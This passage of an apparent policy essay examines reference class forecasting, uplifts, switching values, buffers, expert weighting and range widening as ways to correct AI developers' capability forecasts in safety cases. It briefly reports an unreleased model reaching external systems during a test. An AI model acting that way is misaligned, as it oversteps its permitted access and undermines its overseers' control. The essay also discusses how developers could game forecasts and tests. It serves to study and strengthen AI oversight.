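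The method's advantage also depended on what it was compared with. In Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that it gave the best forecasts for public buildings before the design was complete, but statistical models did better afterwards. Fridgeirsson saw no urgent need for it in Iceland, where the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. In Australia, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic got more accurate results from estimating each project's risks than from the method, though their sample was small.

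Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined both forecasts and decisions for 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. They found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some projects whose costs exceeded their benefits, but would also have rejected some that were worth building. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the method did not improve the projects' overall economic performance.

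In an invented example, two dams are each estimated to cost $100 million and bring benefits of $150 million, but one will cost $200 million and the other $120 million. A 60% uplift raises both cost estimates to $160 million, so the bank rejects both. It avoids a $50 million loss on the first dam but gives up a $30 million gain on the second. If enough dams in the class resembled the second, the uplift would do more harm than good.

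An uplift for AI would involve the same trade-off, because it would delay some models that were safe to release. The right balance could be different, since wrongly releasing a very dangerous model might do far more harm than a delay. That balance depends on the stakes of the decision, so a more accurate forecast isn't enough to determine it.

### The Danish signalling programme

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) follows a project as it unfolded instead of reconstructing old forecasts. In January 2009, the Danish parliament gave the rail agency 23.6 billion kroner to replace all of the country's railway signals. The agency had used reference class forecasting to set the budget. By late 2017, it expected to spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than it had planned.

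Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate. He argues that a network of people, organisations and technical tools produces every estimate, and that each of them influences the result, so no procedure can remove these influences. His earlier thesis, *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes* (2014), describes some of the competing aims. The transport ministry wanted to monitor the programme better, the finance ministry wanted it to finish on time and within budget, and the project managers wanted a tool to help them think.

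Denmark's national auditor, Rigsrevisionen (2017), attributed the trouble to the agency managing the programme with incorrect and misleading information about progress and costs. The agency had also been in dispute with its suppliers over schedules since 2014. These problems arose years after the estimate, and a better reference class would not have solved them.

The auditor's figures also make it less clear that the cost estimate was wrong. Rigsrevisionen put the investment at about 19 billion kroner and the increase at about 4.4 billion, which together come close to the original 23.6 billion. The reserve seems to have roughly covered the overrun known at the time. But the programme was smaller and much later than planned, so staying near the budget was a poor measure of success.

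The choice of reference class may also have contributed to the problem. The programme combined software, technical development and construction, so past rail projects alone would probably have been a poor guide. Danish rules also make little use of a distribution. According to Svejvig (2025), Denmark adds a fixed 50% to construction budgets at the first review and 30% at the second (15% for roads), while Norway calculates P50 and P85 values for each project. This one troubled programme shows that an uplift can't make up for bad management, but not that reference class forecasting fails in general.

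### Bias, error and complexity

Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui blame the complexity of large projects and changes in scope between the first plan and completion. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes their claim that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main causes, though they accept that both occur in some cases. They also argue that Flyvbjerg's 258 projects were unrepresentative, and that adding a lump sum based on other projects grossly oversimplifies reality.

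In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply that scope changes are a cause of overruns but not the root cause. Planners know that scope tends to change, yet they underestimate those changes in project after project. The paper repeats Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would make some estimates too high and others too low, and points out that 86% of the projects in his data overran. Planners have also admitted in interviews that they kept estimates low to help projects win funding.

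Flyvbjerg and colleagues have better evidence than Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui on how common overruns are. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cite an Australian study in which only 34% of projects overran, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that its researchers assumed no early overruns wherever early data were missing, and discarded 56 of the most extreme projects. In one of Love's own studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects overran.

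Its argument about causes is weaker, because most projects can overrun even when their estimates are honest. Suppose three independent problems each have a 30% chance of adding £20 million to a £100 million project. A planner who budgets for the most likely outcome of each problem budgets nothing extra. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so the project will probably overrun even though the planner judged every risk correctly. Flyvbjerg might call this underestimation, but it can happen without wishful thinking or deceit.

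Cantarelli and Jeffrey Pinto, who co-wrote the review, have been on different sides of this dispute. Cantarelli co-signed Flyvbjerg's reply, while Pinto has published with Love. They and their co-authors consider the science "far from settled" and note that some studies have found estimators too pessimistic. Pinto and Love have argued elsewhere that bias and error both contribute.

An uplift can work whichever side is right, as long as future errors resemble past ones. The cause affects how likely that is:

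- If planners are sincerely optimistic, their errors may stay fairly stable, and an uplift suits them well.
- If they are deliberately lowering estimates, they can lower them further once they expect an uplift.
- If complexity causes most of the error, a single uplift will be too large for simple projects and too small for complicated ones. Narrower classes or better control of scope would help more.

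AI developers also change scope. A company may forecast a model's score and then train the model with twice the planned computing power. The error in the forecast will look like poor judgement unless the company recorded the planned computing power, which lets a reviewer tell how much of the error may have come from the change of plan.

### When the misstatement is deliberate

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagree about whether reference class forecasting works against deliberate distortion. According to Park, Flyvbjerg sees little potential for it where political and economic motives are the main cause of inaccurate estimates. Someone who wants a low figure has little reason to use a method that raises it. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method should reduce deliberate distortion too, because it relies on past results instead of the planner's judgement, but only if independent agencies do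 the check.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, since Flyvbjerg also writes that the outside view bypasses human biases. In practice, it matters who controls the calculation. In Edinburgh, the company that wanted to build the tram chose its own reference class and later dropped the uplift, so Kahneman's condition was not met.

Park argues that the fall in British overruns supports Kahneman's explanation. But the study measured only the size of the errors, so its data cannot show which ones were deliberate. The overruns could have fallen because uplifts corrected honest optimism while deliberate distortion continued unchanged.

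### How to test an AI uplift from its first day

Someone introducing an uplift for AI forecasts could avoid most of these problems by recording the developer's own forecast, the corrected forecast and the outturn each time. They could then compare both forecasts with the same outturn, without needing a comparable country or an earlier group of projects. If the errors in the developer's own forecasts shrink, its forecasting has improved. If the corrected forecasts are closer to the outturns than the original ones, the uplift is helping. The uplift for each forecast should be based only on results known when the developer made that forecast.

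This record would not reveal whether developers lower their forecasts because they expect an uplift. One precaution is to collect forecasts for a year before the uplift affects any decisions. A developer could also test this by giving two groups of staff the same information about a future model and telling only one group, chosen at random, that their forecasts will receive an uplift. If that group forecasts lower scores by more than chance would explain, the uplift is changing the forecasts it is meant to correct. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest starting with classroom experiments on how people respond to uplifts.

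The score must penalise forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low. Otherwise the best uplift would be an enormous one, since no model would ever exceed the corrected forecast. Statisticians have a standard score for this. For a P80 forecast of a time horizon, it is:

- 0.8 × the number of hours by which the outturn exceeds the forecast, or
- 0.2 × the number of hours by which the outturn falls below it.

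Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts the true P80 gets the lowest average. Suppose a developer's own P80 is 24 hours, the uplift raises it to 38.4 hours, and the model's actual time horizon is 30 hours. The developer's forecast scores 4.8 and the uplifted forecast 1.7, so the uplift helped. An overly cautious forecast of 200 hours would score 34. If the forecasts vary widely in length, it is better to measure the errors in doublings, so that a few very long time horizons don't dominate the average.

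The record has to include every forecast, even those for models that the developer never releases. Nobody learns what a rejected dam would have cost, but a developer can still test a model it trained but didn't release. A reviewer can then count how often the uplift led to a false alarm and how often it correctly predicted a threshold crossing that the original forecast had missed. The reviewer should decide beforehand how many false alarms one such correct prediction is worth. If the developer cancels a model before training it, there will be no result to compare with the forecast, but the forecast should stay in the record so that others can see how many results are missing.

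Such a test would take time. Suppose an uplift is meant to cover 80% of outturns but covers only 60%. A reviewer would need about 35 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the problem, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Thirty-five forecasts for the same year would not be enough, because their errors would be correlated. Three-month forecasts would give results sooner, but a reviewer would have to test one-year forecasts separately.

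## Other ways to allow for forecast error

An uplift needs a record of past errors, which no AI developer has yet published, and checking whether the uplift works could take years. Other methods need less data, or different data. A reviewer can calculate how wrong a forecast would have to be to change the decision (a switching value), leave a margin chosen by judgement (a buffer), or ask for more frequent tests so that each forecast covers a shorter period. A reviewer can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate before, or widen a forecast's range to allow for past overconfidence.

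| Method | Data needed | How someone could game it | False alarms | Clarity to an outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 14 or more comparable errors for a 95% bound on P80 | Lower the forecast or pick a mild reference class | Predictable from the record | High if the record is public |
| Switching value | None to calculate it, past errors to interpret it | Lower the forecast | Depend on the reviewer's judgement | High, since it is a single ratio |
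| Fixed buffer | None | Choose a small buffer or relax it later | Unknown | High for its size, low for the reason behind it |
| More frequent testing | New test results each time | Test with weak prompting | Cheap if an alarm only leads to more tests | High if the reviewer can see the tests |
| Weighted expert judgement | Ten or so questions with known answers | Answer those honestly, then shade the real forecast | Depend on the experts' ranges | Fairly low |
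| Widened ranges | Past ranges and outcomes, or a factor from another field | State a range that is too narrow | Frequent if the factor is too large | Moderate |

### Switching values

In 2003, HM Treasury told officials to use switching values for benefits and most operating costs, because it lacked the data to set uplifts for them. Officials also had to ask how likely each estimate was to reach its switching value. The UK government now requires switching values for the preferred option in every appraisal, including those that also use an uplift.

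HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates how far the cost of a £2 million investment could rise before the proposal's total costs exceeded its benefits. With benefits of £3.54 million and other costs of £958,000, the investment could cost up to £2.582 million, an overrun of 29%. The example does not estimate how likely a larger overrun is, which depends on what the money buys. The Treasury's average overrun is 24% for standard buildings, which is within that margin, and 51% for non-standard buildings, which exceeds it.

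For the invented 16-hour forecast and 40-hour threshold, the switching value is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. Two of the developer's fourteen past errors exceeded this ratio.

A reviewer with no such record can still learn something from the ratio. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 4.4 times what the seven-month trend had implied, although the lower end of its range was only about twice the trend's value. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it makes an error by a factor of 2.5 hard to dismiss. If the switching value had been 1.1, the reviewer could have rejected the case without any record, and if it had been 50, the forecast would hardly have mattered.

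The same calculation works for safeguards. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of 1% and its safety case can tolerate 5%. Stronger attacks have raised failure rates from threefold to perhaps 90-fold, so a fivefold margin offers little reassurance.

A switching value avoids disputes over which percentile to use, but it doesn't protect against a low forecast. If the developer biases its forecast down from 16 hours to 12, the switching value rises from 2.5 to 3.3 and the safety case looks stronger.

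### Fixed buffers

AI companies already use buffers. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in training efficiency. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still that far below a capability threshold.

The buffer was not based on measured errors. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques, so it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later.

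Anthropic's next policy called for a full assessment after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute. When Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's based its testing schedule on both time and computing power. The South Korean company Naver promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion because they had not committed to a regular schedule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has since rewritten its policy again and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. None of these companies appears to have published a comparison of its buffer with the gains it later measured.

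A buffer that was adequate when a company chose it can become too small. At the ninefold yearly increase that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as an example of normal progress, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, longer than a six-month gap between tests. If the speed of progress doubles, the buffer lasts less than five months. Unlike a trigger based on the calendar, a trigger based on a fourfold increase in computing power adjusts automatically, because that increase also arrives sooner.

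Outsiders can easily see the size of a buffer but may struggle to tell what the company has promised. One commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* guessed that the company's "yellow line" tests were the sixfold buffer. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that a promise to check "routinely" whether six months had passed was weaker than a promise to test every six months. Someone replied that the policy already promised tests every six months.

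### More frequent testing

Shorter forecasts leave less time for errors to grow. Suppose the invented developer forecasts a 16-hour time horizon in one year, assuming that time horizons double every seven months. That implies a time horizon of about 4.9 hours today. To reach 40 hours within a year, it would have to double every four months, a pace forecasters were already considering in early 2026, but reaching 40 hours within three months would require it to double every month.

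Quarterly tests would therefore catch most surprises early on, but the margin shrinks as the model improves. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in a quarter. Once a test shows a time horizon of more than about 24 hours, the developer can no longer assume that it will still be under 40 hours at the next test.

Testing more often can make each test worse, and a company that halves its testing interval may be no safer if its elicitation gap doubles. Anthropic originally planned to test every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some tests in that period also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts, though Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have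 hidden much ability.

A test also gives no more warning than the time left before the model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded from the previous few days' results that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI made these changes partly because an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test.

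OpenAI soon decided that Astra did meet the threshold, so the alarm wasn't false, but the pause gives an idea of how disruptive a false alarm could be. It also shows why a developer can't rely on tests alone. Safeguards can take months to build (Anthropic needed 229 days for its internal method of finding jailbreaks), so the developer has to forecast at least that far ahead. It also needs a forecast to decide whether to start a training run, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

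### Weighting experts by past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of combining experts' estimates that tests the experts first. Researchers have used it for nuclear safety, ice sheets and the volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

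The organisers then score each expert on two qualities:

- Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall where they should. Over 20 questions, about one answer should lie below the expert's 5th percentile and about one above the 95th, with nine on each side of the median in between. An expert with six answers outside the range gets a score close to zero.
- Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't do well by giving ranges so wide that they contain almost anything.

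The product of the two scores determines how much weight the expert gets on the questions of interest.

Most experts need such a check, because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. The differences between experts also seem to last. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. When they shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, experts in the shuffled panels almost never differed as much as those in the real ones, so luck is a poor explanation for the differences.

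Cooke and his co-authors calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. However, the gain came from narrower ranges, and the average score for statistical accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). This trade may suit a planner better than a safety reviewer, who has more to lose from a range that is too narrow than from one that is too wide.

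Much of the benefit doesn't depend on the weights. The average of the experts' medians had an error 1.65 times as large as that of the weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. By these figures, the weights reduced the typical error by only about 12%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but both combinations had medians close to the true answer of 200.

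Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their distributions instead gives a spread from 0 to 11, which reflects the disagreement.

AI developers have good material for calibration questions, because they hold unpublished results from models that outside experts haven't seen. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* notes that researchers can rarely check the method against the quantities they wanted to know, but a one-year forecast of a test score could be checked after a year. The panel of language models that Barrett and colleagues used in place of experts could answer the same calibration questions, which would show whether its members share a bias.

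The calibration questions have to resemble the real forecasting question. Superforecasters did better than domain experts on the laboratory trial but worse on AI benchmarks, so weights based on one kind of question could mislead on another. Hanea and Nane also call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. It offers little protection against an employee who answers the calibration questions honestly and then deliberately skews the forecast that decides a release.

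### Widening the range

Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, used past errors to correct a forecast's stated uncertainty rather than its central value. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) starts with old measurements of physical quantities, such as the masses of particles, that had since been replaced by much more precise ones. He divided each old error by the standard deviation that the original researchers had reported. Many errors exceeded three standard deviations, whereas few would have if the researchers had judged their uncertainty correctly.

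He found the same pattern, but worse, in United Nations population projections for 133 countries and US government projections of energy use. The forecasters had given low and high estimates, and he treated half the distance between them as one standard deviation.

To describe the pattern, he supposed that the true standard deviation is larger than the stated one by a random amount, whose size depends on a single number, u. When u is 0, the stated uncertainty is right. For large errors, the chance of missing by more than x stated standard deviations is roughly:

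chance ≈ e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6)), for u of at least 1 and x of at least 3

| Source of the estimate | u | Chance of an error above three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly stated uncertainty (normal distribution) | 0 | 0.3% |
| Physical measurements | about 1 | about 10% |
| Population and energy projections | about 3 | about 33% |

On average, the true standard deviation is then about 1.8 times the stated one for physical measurements and 3.4 times for the projections.

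These factors may still be too low, because Shlyakhter removed the worst cases. He left out 31 countries with extreme errors and about a quarter of the energy projections, which had missed by more than 100 stated standard deviations. He attributed such misses to causes outside the forecasting model, but a safety case has to allow for those causes too.

Overconfidence did not go away with practice. Measurements of a free neutron's lifetime became more accurate over the years, but their errors did not shrink relative to the stated uncertainty. Energy projections made in 1987 for 1990 were somewhat better than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the actual values fell outside them about as often. A developer that moves from yearly to quarterly forecasts may likewise make smaller errors but remain just as overconfident.

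Suppose the hypothetical developer gives its 16-hour forecast a standard deviation of half a doubling, which implies about a two-in-three chance of a result between 11 and 23 hours. The 40-hour threshold is 1.3 doublings above the forecast, or 2.6 standard deviations. If the developer's range is taken at face value, the chance of crossing the threshold is 0.4%. Widening the range with u = 1 raises that chance to about 7%, and u = 3 raises it to about 18%, while the central forecast stays at 16 hours.

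A reviewer can allow for forecast error without any record of AI forecasts, by borrowing a value of u from another field. Shlyakhter did so for sea levels, where he had no past forecasts to check. He took u = 1 as a minimum and reported that the chance of a rise above 150 cm by 2050 went up 3,400-fold, to 1.8%. That multiple is doubtful, because the projection he quotes, 33 cm with a standard deviation of 32 cm, implies an increase of a little over 200-fold, to about 3%. With either figure, a rise that looked negligible becomes likely enough that a planner should consider it.

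Borrowing a widening factor from another field is risky because nobody knows which field AI forecasts resemble. In the 2025 survey, the ranges for benchmark scores needed no widening, but those for company revenue were too narrow. Shlyakhter acknowledged that a default factor ignores the quality of a particular study. He advised researchers to state the factor separately and apply it last, so that a reader can remove it.

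Widening the forecast range suits errors that fall in both directions, as they did in the energy projections. Most forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been too low, and widening the range around them would still leave it centred too low.

### The objection that no reference class exists

All of these methods are less reliable when the thing being forecast is unlike anything in the past. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

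They add that a good track record on other questions doesn't help. If someone who has called many elections correctly announces that aliens will land within a year, their record on elections is no reason to believe it. Scoring also can't be used to tell who is good at estimating rare events. If one forecaster always gave the true probability, and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Without such a check, estimates vary widely. In the persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

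The objection is convincing for the top-level probability in a safety case, and it applies to the alternatives as much as to an uplift. Cooke's weights depend on skill carrying over from one question to another, and a borrowed value of u depends on overconfidence carrying over. Shlyakhter himself warned that data on past misunderstandings can't prevent a misunderstanding of a significantly different situation.

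This objection is much weaker against forecasts of intermediate quantities such as test scores and time horizons, and Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves. They consider forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and accept that someone who has predicted earlier milestones well is likely to predict later ones well.

But they also point out that a milestone may mean little. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 because the question defined parity by exam performance, a definition they thought too weak to matter for policy. Adding an uplift to a forecast can't make a weakly defined milestone more relevant to policy.

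### Using the methods together

Switching values combine easily with uplifts. In its 2003 guidance, HM Treasury told officials to show both where appropriate. A developer could report that its case fails at 2.5 times the forecast and that its P80 ratio is 2.4, so that a reviewer can see how narrow the margin is. The two figures are not independent evidence if they rely on the same record of errors.

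More frequent testing helps to build that record, since each new test provides a result to compare with the forecast, although quarterly and yearly forecasts still need separate uplifts. A developer that knows how much its models improved between past tests can also set its buffer at the 80th percentile of those gains, instead of choosing sixfold by judgement. Such a buffer is very close to an uplift, and it would give a company a measured basis for the safety margin that the EU Code requires.

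An expert panel can provide the forecast that the uplift corrects. The reviewer should then calculate the uplift from the past errors of the panel's weighted forecasts, because the weighting has already removed some of the individual experts' errors.

A P80 uplift already allows for the spread of past errors, so widening the range around it would count that spread twice. It is better to correct the central forecast with the P50 uplift and then widen the range. In the example, the P50 ratio of 1.4 raises the forecast from 16 hours to 22.4. With the same stated standard deviation and u = 1, the chance of crossing 40 hours is then about 16%, compared with 7% from widening alone.
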